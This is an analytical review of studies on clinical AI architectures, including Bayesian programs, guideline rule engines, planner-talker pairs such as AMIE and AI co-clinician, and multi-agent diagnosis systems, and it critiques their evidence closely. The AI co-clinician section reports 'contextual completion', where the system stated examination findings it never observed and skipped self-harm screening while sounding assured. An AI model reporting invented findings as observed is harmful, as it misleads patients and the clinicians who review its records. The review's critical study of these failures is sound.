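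On AgentClinic-MedQA, however, MoBayes scored 83.1, a plain chain-of-thought prompt scored 84.1, and a simplified version of MEDDxAgent, a system that divides the work among several language-model agents, scored 88.9. The confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that MoBayes is worse, but it no longer had a large lead, even though its list of findings came partly from patient descriptions included with the benchmark. One likely reason is that its likelihoods for DDXPlus came from the same synthetic collection as the test patients. AgentClinic-MedQA has no such records, so GPT-5.4-nano supplied the likelihoods, and MoBayes had no statistics that its rivals lacked.

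### Giving both sides the same knowledge

Kesmen and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a control. They asked GPT-5.4 which findings go with each of 18 diseases and how often, and built MoBayes's knowledge base from the replies. They then asked GPT-5.4 for such frequencies again and generated test patients from its answers. They did the same with Gemini 3.1. In each case MoBayes, paired with a small model from the same family, drew on the same medical knowledge as the full-size model working alone.

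| 50 patients each | Right disease ranked first | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 83 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72% | 84 |
| GPT-5.4-nano alone | 52% | 48 |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64% | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 70% | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone | 62% | 75 |

The group concludes that MoBayes still outperforms the standalone system in this setting. This is true of the small models, especially GPT-5.4-nano, but the full-size models did slightly better than MoBayes in both families. Real symptoms come in clusters, but the group generated these patients by drawing each finding independently. This favoured MoBayes, because its program assumes that findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease.

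MoBayes did score higher on less common diseases, with a combined score of 84 against GPT-5.4's 75, and 82 against 79 in the Gemini test. On common diseases, the full-size models led 95 to 83 and 88 to 69 in the same two tests. An advantage on less common diseases would matter for a patient with an embolism, but these subgroups come from a sample of only 50.

The control therefore supports only a narrow claim, that a small model attached to an explicit program can come close to a model that costs about ten times as much per token. That may be reason enough for a clinic that wants to recalculate every decision to choose the program. The control doesn't support the broader claim that taking the decision away from a language model makes the decision more accurate. The DDXPlus results don't settle whether a large model could have matched MoBayes with the same statistics. One baseline had the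 list of possible diseases and still fell short, but no baseline had the table of likelihoods.

MoBayes did worse when the patients were generated from a different table than the one it was using. Its score fell from 83 to 69 when it used the GPT-5.4 table on patients generated from Gemini's, and from 78 to 61 when it used Gemini's table on patients generated from GPT-5.4's. Each table contained only about half of the findings that the other model's patients had. Being able to swap the table is useful only if someone has a suitable one for the local population.

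### When the arithmetic is right and the answer is wrong

Leaving a disease off MoBayes's list also distorts the probabilities of the others, because the listed probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose our patient has a pulmonary embolism, but nobody entered that disease in the table. After the clear yes about the pain, influenza has a product of 0.03 and pneumonia 0.12, so the program gives pneumonia a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.57. If the threshold is 0.75, the program can now wrongly diagnose pneumonia, whereas it would have withheld a diagnosis with embolism on the list.

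Kesmen and colleagues describe abstention as a safety valve for diseases missing from the list, but the example shows that it can fail in such cases. Their experiments cannot show how often this happens, because every test patient had a disease on the list. The longest list they tested had 49 diseases, about a tenth as many as INTERNIST-I covered in the early 1980s.

Assuming that findings are independent also creates false confidence. Suppose the program next asks whether it hurts to cough, the patient says yes, and the likelihoods are the same as for pain on breathing in. Both pains probably come from the same irritated lining around the lung, so the second answer adds almost nothing. But the program multiplies the likelihoods in again, which lowers the probability of influenza from 0.14 to 0.02 and raises that of embolism from 0.29 to 0.42. In the group's published sample session, the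 patient says that they currently smoke. Four questions later, the program asks whether they are a former smoker and counts the predictable "no" as separate evidence.

Other models can represent links between findings. One is the Bayesian network, which guides the history-taking system in *ProbMedTOD* (2026). The MoBayes group notes that richer models could replace its own, but they take more computation, and a language model filling in the table would have to supply many more probabilities.

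The MoBayes results show signs of overconfidence. At a threshold of 0.95, the version with GPT-5.4-nano diagnosed 32 of the 50 DDXPlus patients and was wrong about four of them. If its probabilities were accurate, it should have been wrong about fewer than two. Five of the six language models had error rates of 10 per cent or more at this threshold, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a rate of 3 per cent. The numbers are small and every model was tested on the same 50 patients, so the results suggest overconfidence but don't measure it reliably. Double-counted symptoms or misread answers could explain it. A clinic that sets the threshold at 0.95 can't assume that 95 per cent of the resulting diagnoses will be right.

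The thresholds behind the headline scores were much lower. The group chose the threshold with the best combined score for each language model, then reported results on the same 50 patients. Tuning on the test patients can inflate a result, but it barely did here, because the GPT-5.4-nano version would have scored 88 on DDXPlus without ever abstaining. The threshold chosen for that version was 0.2, which lets the program give a diagnosis with only a 20 per cent estimated chance of being right. The headline scores therefore come from a system that almost always gives a diagnosis. With a more cautious threshold of 0.95, the same version would leave 36 per cent of patients without one.

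An explicit program is also affected by mistakes in the input it gets from a language model. The group examined 83 wrong diagnoses across the six versions of MoBayes. In 41 of them, the program had received "yes" for more than two findings that were absent from the patient's profile. In 16, the knowledge base could not have reliably distinguished the competing diseases even with perfect information. Some of the false findings came from the simulated patients, which occasionally made up symptoms, rather than from the parser. Versions with better language models tended to have fewer such errors.

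*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system that combines symbolic rules with probabilities. In ablations, each of its two methods for handling uncertainty improved accuracy over rules alone, but on messages from the medical website iCliniq, the system did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. It relies on GPT-4o to extract the symptoms, so it has little room to do better when a description is vague.

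Whether MoBayes counts a finding can also depend on when the patient mentions it. The program ignores an aching calf if the patient mentions it in reply to an unrelated question, but could count it in the opening message, because it extracts several findings at once from that message.

Nobody has yet reported how MoBayes performs with real patients, who may describe their symptoms less completely than a simulator does. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a study by Bean and colleagues in which a language model's accuracy fell sharply when real people supplied the information. Similar commercial products exist. Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage* describes a tool that joins language models to a Bayesian model and reports a usability study with more than 17,000 real users, but usability results don't show whether the tool's advice was correct.

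### Following written rules

Some clinical decisions need no probabilities, because a guideline already sets out what to do. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built MedDEx, a system for such cases, mainly in cancer care. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields, such as molecular test results. A program calculates the cancer's stage and follows the guideline's branches to a treatment category. The language model then writes the treatment plan.

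Their most informative experiment gave the program and a language model the same patient data and cancer stage, and had each choose the treatment category. The program's choice matched the category taken from clinicians' plans in 79.9 per cent of lung cancer cases. The language model's choice matched in 38.3 per cent of cases when it was given only the list of categories, and in 59.5 per cent when it was also given the guideline's entry rules. Prompting it to reason step by step barely changed the figure (58.3 per cent), and adding nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4 per cent. Because the inputs were the same, this comparison isolates the decision step better than the main MoBayes results do.

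A second ablation kept the program's rules unchanged but degraded its inputs. With structured fields and a calculated stage, the program's category matched the clinicians' in 67.0 per cent of cases. With a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the language model, agreement fell to 24.7 per cent. The form of the input mattered more here than the choice between rules and a language model did in the first ablation.

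These results may not carry over to stronger models. Lu and colleagues tested only small ones, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a large model might follow a written guideline much more reliably. The advantage also varied by task. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3 per cent of cases on one benchmark, compared with 83.2 per cent for the model alone. On a multiple-choice benchmark, it led the best rival by less than half a percentage point. In the full lung cancer task, letting the language model rather than the program choose the category reduced agreement with the reference treatment plans by only 3.2 points. Even the best version identified the exact cancer stage in fewer than a third of cases.

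MedDEx also separates the clinical decision from the language model less strictly than its rules suggest. When the guideline permits several treatments, the model chooses among them, and it receives the original record again when it writes the plan. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the code for the rules, which the authors then tested and reviewed. Drafting rules is easier to supervise than deciding on treatment for an individual patient, because a clinician can inspect the rules once before use and they then stay the same.

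A flowchart can also make the clinical decisions in a conversation with a patient. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a system built on 100 charts from an American Medical Association family guide, converted into a form that a computer can follow. TriageMD picks a chart that matches the patient's complaint, asks its yes-or-no questions and ends with advice such as seeing a doctor. One language model interprets the patient's answers and another words the questions, but the chart determines where each answer leads. A clinician can review the exact path through the chart and edit a chart that gives poor advice.

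TriageMD handled 99.1 per cent of 37,200 synthetic answers acceptably, which includes cases where it was unsure and asked again, as it usually did when answers were vague. A combination of text matching and a language model chose the right chart for 84.7 per cent of 2,000 synthetic opening statements, compared with 82.1 per cent for text matching alone and 78.4 per cent for the language model alone. If the system chooses the right chart 84.7 per cent of the time and has a 99.1 per cent chance of handling each answer correctly, it will get the whole route right for about 80 per cent of patients who answer six questions.

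Liu and colleagues found that symptoms that often occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, were a common cause of choosing the wrong chart. Our patient could easily end up on a chart for coughs or fevers that has no questions about clots, and the system has no way to detect the mistake. The trace would show that the system followed every step correctly, but on the wrong chart. The study didn't test a language model on the same cases without charts, so it doesn't show whether the charts improved the advice.

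A system can also use rules only when the stakes are highest. *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) describes a counselling system that checks every message for signs of a crisis before a language model can respond. If it finds any, it bypasses the model and sends a prewritten message with emergency contacts. When the developers removed this check, the system's average safety rating fell from 4.61 to 3.72 out of 5, with the worst effects in conversations about suicide. Another language model rated the replies, so the ratings don't measure whether people came to harm.

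The check also raised false alarms in 10 of 783 English cases. One person wrote that they had been thinking about death but were not suicidal, and still received the emergency message. Someone can trace that error to particular phrases and correct it, which would be much harder if a language model had made the judgement. But loosening the rule to prevent this error might cause the system to miss someone who denies being suicidal but is in danger.

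### When the program does not have the last word

In many systems that contain explicit programs, a language model controls those programs. *CardioAgent* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini a set of heart-disease calculators, access to patient records and a searchable collection of guidelines. On nine synthetic cases, the model scored 55.6 per cent with a general prompt, 66.7 per cent with a cardiology prompt and 100 per cent with the complete system. The complete system added the records, calculators and guidelines all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the calculators contributed. The calculators are as easy to inspect as any formula, but the language model decides whether to use them. In one case, it skipped the drug-interaction checker it was supposed to use and still gave the right answer.

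Moving the decision out of the language model doesn't necessarily make it readable. *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes an external planner that uses one model to choose questions and another to rank diseases. The planner receives the patient's history as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A reviewer could see which diseases it ranked highest, but couldn't trace the reasons the way they could with a table of likelihoods.

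A language model can also change the program's decision at the last step. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), a symbolic program questions the patient and selects a diagnosis. A language model, instructed to act as a board-certified physician, then checks whether the diagnosis is plausible and may replace it with another from the program's list of candidates. This check might catch some of the errors described above, such as an embolism that the program ranked too low because it counted a symptom twice. But if the model replaces the diagnosis, the program's calculation doesn't explain the final choice, and the reviewer has only the model's one-sentence reason.

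## What happens when one model plans and another talks to the patient?

When a second language model does the planning, a reviewer can read the plan but can't redo the decision the way they can redo a calculation in MoBayes. The case for this design therefore depends more on how well it performs. Developers have run randomized comparisons of three such systems: AMIE and AI co-clinician, both from Google, and Limbic's reasoning layer for psychotherapy.

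The two Google systems use separate models mainly for speed. Patients expect a reply within seconds in a text chat and almost at once on a video call, but a language model can take more than a minute to read several clinical guidelines and weigh treatments. Google's developers therefore use a fast model to talk to the patient and a slower one to plan.

### How AMIE plans a patient's care

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, preprint March 2025, final article in *Nature* June 2026) describes a version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits. AMIE consists of a dialogue agent, which chats with the patient, and a management agent, which plans the tests and treatment.

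The dialogue agent handles each message in three steps, which together take a few seconds. It decides what to ask or answer next and whether to end the conversation, drafts a reply, and then revises the draft against a list of criteria. It also keeps a record across visits, with a summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and the current management plan.

The management agent starts by generating up to five queries to search a collection of 627 British clinical guidelines. It can take in about six full guidelines at a time. While the search runs, it writes four draft plans without the guidelines, then merges them into a final plan using the guidelines it found. A fixed template makes it analyse the patient, set objectives and list actions with citations, in that order. Software blocks any output that doesn't fit the template, so citations must use a permitted format or set of values.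 This makes a citation easy to look up, but doesn't guarantee that the guideline supports the recommendation.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample plan for an invented patient with an undiagnosed pheochromocytoma. The plan has 14 items, divided into things to ask or measure during the visit, tests to order, and treatments and advice. Ten cite a guideline.

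In AMIE, the agent that talks to the patient also makes decisions. This dialogue agent keeps the list of diagnoses and chooses the next question, guided by a plan from the management agent. The plan can be out of date, because a full run of the management agent takes about 80 seconds and so AMIE updates the plan only every few turns. Suppose our patient with the fever and painful breathing mentions last month's knee operation. The dialogue agent replies within seconds, using a plan that the management agent wrote before the patient mentioned the operation. The dialogue agent has access to the whole conversation, so it may well ask about swelling in the leg anyway. But the plan wouldn't explain that question, and a reviewer would have to look elsewhere for the reason AMIE asked it.

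The developers defend this arrangement in the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), which *Nature* published with the article. They call the delay a necessary trade-off for acceptable speed and report that the plan stays the same in most turns. When the conversation ends, the management agent writes a final plan using everything the patient mentioned.

### AMIE against 21 doctors

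The trial used 100 scenarios, each with three visits, spread evenly over five specialties. Trained actors played every scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India, without being told which was which. Specialists, who also didn't know, then rated the results. For the preprint, one specialist rated each case. For the *Nature* article, the team collected three ratings per case and used the median, which widened AMIE's lead on some measures. The peer review file gives these revised figures:

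| Plans with a favourable rating, visits 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95 / 96 / 98 | 72 / 80 / 81 |
| Free of significant error | 96 / 96 / 98 | 90 / 91 / 89 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 95 / 95 | 62 / 65 / 67 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91 / 93 / 97 | 78 / 75 / 79 |
| Treatments supported by a cited guideline | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 91 / 86 |

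All of these differences are statistically significant except those for errors at the first two visits. Schaekermann (2026) describes them fairly modestly in Google's announcement, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, saying that AMIE matched the doctors overall and surpassed them in precision and in following guidelines. The authors caution that AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care, Nature Asia (2026) reports.

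The test suited AMIE in some ways. The scenario writers based each case on two guidelines from the collection that AMIE searched whenever it made a plan. The doctors could also use the guidelines, with no time limit after each consultation, but the guidelines were British and the doctors may rarely have used them at work. One of *Nature*'s referees, a physician, read two sample cases and questioned the standard of the comparison. In one case, about rheumatoid arthritis, the referee thought the doctor had reached a conclusion before asking enough questions.

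The specialists rated each transcript together with the questionnaire that AMIE or the doctor completed after the visit. AMIE's answers drew on the final plan, which the management agent wrote after the conversation. A high score therefore shows that AMIE produced a good plan, but not necessarily that the patient heard all of it.

The trial also had no group that used AMIE without its management agent, so it shows how the whole system compares with doctors but not whether dividing the work between two agents helped.

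### A planner on a video call

AI co-clinician, described in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to live video, using a Talker and a Clinical Planner. The Talker speaks with the patient and picks up visible and audible signs such as laboured breathing. The Planner follows the consultation without having to respond at once. It keeps track of the symptoms so far, the diagnoses still possible and the questions still to ask, and compares them with clinical protocols. It then sends the Talker instructions, such as to fill a gap in the history or to guide the patient through an examination like raising an arm against resistance.

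This trial did include a group without the planner. Ten hospital doctors in training played patients in 20 scenarios, speaking with the full system, the Talker alone, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one of three experienced physicians. Each group had 30 consultations, 120 in all. The doctors playing patients didn't know which AI system they were speaking to, but they knew when they were speaking to a physician. After each call, they graded it on a general scale and on a checklist for that scenario, giving each checklist item 0, 1 or 2 points. Some items covered red flags, signs of a possible emergency that a clinician must ask about. In a case of back pain, for example, the checklist required questions about fever, chills and injected drugs.

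| Share of available checklist points (%) | GPT-Realtime | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (how urgently to send the patient where) | 55 | 92 | 92 |
| Red flags | 20 | 67 | 87 |
| Physical examination | 18 | 51 | 73 |

The comparison with GPT-Realtime is weak evidence about the effect of separating planning from conversation, because the two systems use different companies' models. GPT-Realtime also couldn't watch continuous video, so the researchers let it request still images.

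The Talker alone is a much better baseline, and the full system scored higher than it in every domain of both the general scale and the checklists. The largest gains were in history taking, clinical reasoning, red flags and physical examination. The actors' comments suggest this was partly because consultations without the planner were shorter and the Talker tended to leave most of the tests and diagnosis to a doctor the patient would see in person. Reminding the Talker to keep asking questions might have produced part of the same gain.

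With 30 consultations per group, the size of the gains is uncertain, and the people who graded each consultation had also taken part in it. But the checklists were fairly consistent. Two different actors played ten of the scenarios, and their rankings of the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime agreed well on red flags (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their rankings showed essentially no agreement (−0.06) on how well the doctor or system dealt with the patient's concerns, which is part of the general scale.

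### What the planner did not prevent

On the general scale, AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians. It scored 73 per cent for its list of possible diagnoses, against their 84, and 82 per cent for its management plan, against their 90. The checklists revealed omissions that didn't show up in these ratings. In a case of depression, the system didn't properly screen for self-harm, although the planner is meant to find such gaps. In another case, it told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. Shah and colleagues note that the system remained articulate and professional even when it left out important questions, whereas the physicians became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition. A patient could therefore take a physician's hesitation as a warning, but would get no such warning from the system.

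The most worrying failure was one the group calls contextual completion. The system sometimes reported examination findings it had never elicited or observed, because they fitted the direction the case seemed to be taking. In a pancreatitis case, it inferred rebound tenderness (pain when pressure on the abdomen is released) without asking the questions needed to establish it. It also reported specific stethoscope sounds when nobody had listened for any.

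Suppose our patient joins by video, and the system tells them that their calves look normal, though they have never shown their legs to the camera. If that finding enters the record as an observation, ranking embolism last looks reasonable. The plan's reasoning would be valid but its premise false, and a reviewer could discover this only from the recording. Shah and colleagues attribute such errors to language models' tendency to predict likely text, which adding a second language model doesn't remove.

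They recommend that future systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and that evaluations use records that link every conclusion to the moment in the consultation that supports it. The labels would make the plan more useful to a reviewer, provided that something other than the same model checks them, because a model that invents a finding, such as a normal calf, could also label it "observed".

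### Limbic's reasoning layer

The Limbic Layer applies Ross Harper's idea of a second reasoning system to psychotherapy conversations with general-purpose language models. In Limbic's app, the layer does the most during structured therapy sessions and little while a user chats freely.

Rollwage and colleagues tested the layer with four models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Each of 227 participants had a live, unscripted session with one of these models alone, one of them with the layer added, or a licensed therapist trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymous transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of a therapist's skills, including how well they structure the session and help patients question their own beliefs.

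Models with the layer scored 43 per cent higher on average than models alone. This is a relative difference, so an average of 30 points without the layer would become about 43 with it. The clinicians preferred the version with the layer 83 per cent of the time, and the layer helped all four models by a similar amount. Models with the layer also scored higher than the human therapists, although the participants rated the two about equally.

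This comparison isolates the layer's effect better than the one between AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime because it uses the same models with and without the layer. Results were also similar across four models, so it is unlikely that the layer only corrected a quirk in one of them. But the scale measures how well someone conducts a session, so higher scores don't show that patients got better.

Limbic also has data on recovery, but they come from ordinary use of its app, where nobody assigned users to more or less exposure to the layer. The company analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people, some using a public wellbeing app in North America and others patients of the British National Health Service who were also seeing a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52 per cent of the users with the most exposure recovered, compared with 33 per cent of those with less.

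The difference could arise even if the layer had no effect. The layer is most active in structured sessions, so people who complete more of these sessions get more exposure to it, and they may also be more motivated or less severely ill. Suppose that, whatever the app does, 60 per cent of motivated users recover and 25 per cent of the rest do. If 77 per cent of the high-exposure group are motivated, about 52 per cent of that group will recover (0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 25). If only 23 per cent of the low-exposure group are motivated, about 33 per cent will recover (0.23 × 60 + 0.77 × 25). The real proportions are unknown, and the layer may well help people recover. Finding out would require randomly assigning users to the app with or without the layer and following both groups for the same ten weeks.

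### What else disappears with the planner

Shah and colleagues conclude from their ablation that the two-agent architecture is responsible for the improvement. The experiment supports a slightly different claim, that the Talker does better with the planner than without it. Removing the planner takes away several things at once:

- the computation that a second model spends on the case
- the planner's instructions, such as to keep track of unanswered questions
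- any medical knowledge it brings, such as protocols or guidelines
- the separation itself, meaning that one model plans and another speaks

Any of the first three could also improve a single-agent system. A developer could give one model a checklist of red flags, let it think longer before each reply, or put the relevant guideline in its prompt. Limbic's trial has the same problem, since a language model might also become a better therapist if its prompt contained a detailed therapy manual.

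To isolate the effect of separation, researchers would need to compare the pair with a single agent that has the same model, instructions, guidelines and computing time. Liévin and colleagues come closest to this in an ablation of AMIE. They tested two dialogue agents, one with a simple prompt and one that plans, drafts and refines each reply, each with and without the management agent. The second dialogue agent on its own is especially useful for comparison because it plans before it replies without handing the planning to another agent. They ran all four versions with three language models, including the fine-tuned model from the trial. One language model played the patients in the same 100 scenarios and rated the 300 visits.

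| Management plans rated appropriate (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Fine-tuned 1.5 Flash (used in the trial) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 77.7 | 69.7 | 95.0 |
| Simple prompt, with management agent | 80.3 | 78.7 | 94.7 |
| Plans, drafts and refines | 82.0 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| Plans, drafts and refines, with management agent | 79.0 | 72.3 | 93.7 |

With the model from the trial, adding the management agent to the simple dialogue agent raised the score by 9 points. Having the dialogue agent plan, draft and refine, without a second agent, raised it by 6. The full system, which combined both, scored 72 per cent. That is lower than with either addition alone, and below the 85 per cent or so expected if the two gains were independent. With the other two models, the management agent also slightly lowered the score of the dialogue agent that planned, drafted and refined. A drop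 of 3 points is only about ten visits out of 300 and may be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that the dialogue agent benefits from more reasoning and that a second agent is just one way to supply it.

Liévin and colleagues conclude that the full system did best on the vast majority of criteria. Their tables largely support this when the full system is compared with the simple prompt, but not when it is compared with the dialogue agent that already plans, drafts and refines. With each of the three models, adding the management agent to that dialogue agent lowered nearly as many of the 25 scores as it raised, and most of the changes were small.

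However, the ablation may underestimate the management agent. The agent's main purpose is to apply guidelines, but the researchers left out all criteria about guidelines because they hadn't adapted the automatic rater to judge them. The human specialists in the trial did rate guideline use, and AMIE did well on it. The ablation also gave the pair of agents more computing time and knowledge than the single agent. This would normally favour the pair, so its lack of a clear advantage is more striking.

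The choice of model mattered far more than the arrangement of agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt scored 95 per cent, almost 23 points more than the full system with the older model. This gap may be inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the rater, and language models tend to favour their own output. This bias should have less effect on comparisons within a column of the table.

Another experiment by the group tested the management agent without any conversation. The researchers gave it written descriptions of 20 further cases and had a language model compare its plans with reference plans. The plans improved when the agent was given guidelines, when a fixed template replaced an ordinary chain of thought, and when the agent wrote several drafts before the final version. No second agent was involved, so these gains must have come from knowledge, instructions and computation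 rather than from separating the agents. The language model preferred AMIE's plans to the reference plans at least 75 per cent of the time for every version tested. The researchers attribute this partly to a bias towards machine-written text.

*Nature*'s referees raised the same doubts. One wrote that it was still unclear whether the multi-agent set-up was necessary with newer models. Another, Cheng-Kuang Wu, concluded that the gains came mainly from better underlying models, and considered this a useful finding in itself. Both pointed to a test of 600 questions about medicines. On the half based on American drug labels, AMIE with Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 76.3 per cent correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 74.7 per cent. On the British half, the scores were 62.7 and 62.2 per cent. AMIE had the harder task because it had to find the right label, while the standalone model was given it.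 But the test involved no conversation, so it had little to do with the split between talking and planning.

The split is still useful on a video call, where a model can't fall silent for 80 seconds to read guidelines. A separate planner can read them while the first model keeps talking. Separation may then be valuable because it makes time for extra reasoning, even if a single agent with the same time would reason just as well. Shah and colleagues tried a single agent that adjusted how much it reasoned, and found that two agents balanced fluency and depth better. They give no figures for that comparison, which would be more informative about separation than their comparison using patient actors. Someone who writes to a clinic in the evening and expects an answer in the morning doesn't need a fast model in front of a slow one, so the argument from speed is also weaker when patients can wait.

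### Did anyone test whether the plans were easier to inspect?

These trials mainly measured reliability, though the red-flag scores give some evidence on safety. None of their main results shows whether reading the plan lets a clinician understand the system's decision or catch its mistakes. In Limbic's trial, the clinicians rated transcripts, which don't show the reasoning behind a reply. Shah and colleagues' grading scales cover the consultation, not the planner's instructions.

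The AMIE trial came closest to testing whether this design makes an agent easier to inspect, because specialists rated whether the treatments cited a guideline. AMIE's did in all 100 scenarios at every visit. Reviewers can check a citation, but the trial didn't measure whether citations helped them make better or faster judgements.

AMIE also produced more than 1,200 reasoning traces during the trial, which record how the management agent analysed each patient and reached its plan. A referee found an error in a published trace for a patient with depression. The trace included advice to explain the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The error didn't reach the final plan. The referee asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer. The developers replied that experts would have to read all the traces to find out, which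 they considered prohibitive and beyond the scope of the study.

The same referee compared the sample plan for pheochromocytoma with the British guideline and noticed that the plan didn't mention genetic testing. Both findings show that an expert can detect mistakes in AMIE's written plans and reasoning, and the developers added notes about them to the article. But the referee was motivated and had plenty of time and only a few examples to read. If experts can't practically review 1,200 traces for a paper in *Nature*, a clinic is unlikely to review every trace from a working day.

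Outsiders can inspect the three systems to different degrees. Google published AMIE's prompts and an example of its reasoning, and agreed to release all the scenarios and AMIE's responses, but not the fine-tuned model. It has withheld the code and prompts for AI co-clinician, citing the risks of unsupervised medical use. Limbic's layer is proprietary, so outside researchers would need the company's permission to run the ablation that would show whether the 43 per cent improvement comes from separation, therapeutic knowledge or more computation.

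A company could keep its code and methods private and still let a clinic inspect individual cases by giving it the plan behind every reply. Without those plans, a clinic using Limbic's layer could read everything a patient was told in a session that went badly, but would depend on Limbic to find out what the layer had recommended.

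## Does dividing the work among several agents make it more reliable?

Some developers divide the work among more agents than AMIE's two. One agent handles the databases, another does the analysis, and several more debate the diagnosis, as a hospital team might discuss a difficult case. The developers hope that each agent will do the part it does best and that the agents will catch each other's mistakes.

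Agents can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose three agents each diagnose 80 per cent of patients correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right for about 90 per cent of patients (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). If they all fail on the same patients, the vote will still be right for only 80 per cent, so using three agents costs more than using one and is no more accurate.

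### Separating retrieval from analysis

TxAgent is a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, trained to look up treatment information in more than 200 biomedical tools, including American drug labels. In *CureAgent*, Xie and Zhang (2025) examined 73 multiple-choice questions, out of 413, that TxAgent got wrong. About two-thirds of the errors were failures of retrieval or reasoning. In the vast majority of these, TxAgent had found enough evidence but gave an answer the evidence didn't support. An agent making this kind of error might look up a blood thinner for our patient, retrieve a warning about another drug the patient takes, and recommend the blood thinner anyway. Most of the remaining errors were answers in the wrong format.

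Xie and Zhang mainly blame the model's size. Training had made TxAgent good at using the tools, and untrained models of similar size got at most slightly more than half its score. But TxAgent couldn't keep a long chain of evidence in order. Their system, CureAgent, therefore uses copies of TxAgent only as "executors", which run searches with the tools. It keeps the searches that the copies made most often and passes the results to an "analyst", the much larger general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which weighs the evidence and answers. An ordinary program then corrects the answer's format. This design separates tool use from the decision, but the analyst still both makes the decision and writes the answer.

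The system won a prize at CURE-Bench, a competition on treatment questions held at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. These are scores on the competition's final test set:

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 69.6 |
| TxAgent alone | 69.3 |
| TxAgent, majority vote of 30 runs | 73.5 |
| One executor and one analyst | 74.7 |
| Three groups of ten executors, each with an analyst | 81.4 |
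| The same, with web search for the analysts | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with web search | 81.3 |

One executor and one analyst together scored 5.4 points more than TxAgent alone and 11.6 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Xie and Zhang call the decoupling the "primary driver" of the improvement. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone could not look things up, and adding ordinary web search closed more than half of its gap to the pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, scored 74.8 with web search, about the same as the pair. Xie and Zhang report no test of Gemini using TxAgent's tools by itself, a comparison that would isolate the effect of dividing the work.

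The division between the executors and the analyst is also incomplete, because the executors pass on both the evidence and the line of reasoning that most of them followed. The analyst's input therefore also indicates which answer the weaker model favored.

TxAgent's repeated runs show how much agents built on one model share their errors. If each run had an independent 69.3 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote over 30 runs would be right about 98 per cent of the time. It was right 73.5 per cent of the time, so the runs mostly failed on the same questions.

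Pooling the results can also discard important information. Suppose only two of 30 executors look up the risk of clots after knee surgery. If the system keeps only the most common searches, the analyst won't receive that information. Xie and Zhang therefore split the executors into three groups of ten, gave each group its own analyst, and had the analysts vote. This raised the score from 80.5 to 81.4, a small gain that could be due to chance. Adding more tools or evidence didn't always help either. TxAgent's accuracy on a validation set fell from 92.0 to 87.5 per cent when its library grew from about 200 tools to more than 600, and accuracy also fell when the evidence exceeded roughly 12,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

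### One model in five roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, divides a diagnosis among five virtual doctors. One language model, GPT-5 in the main tests, plays all five. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) describes their roles in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and points out findings that don't fit it. The fourth looks for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. After each discussion, the system asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

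The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It began with a short description of the patient and had to request all other information from another model, which had the full case. Each medical test had a notional price.

| | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference materials | 36.1 | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9 | $8,409 |
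| MAI-DxO | 83.2 | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO with a tighter budget | 79.6 | $1,303 |

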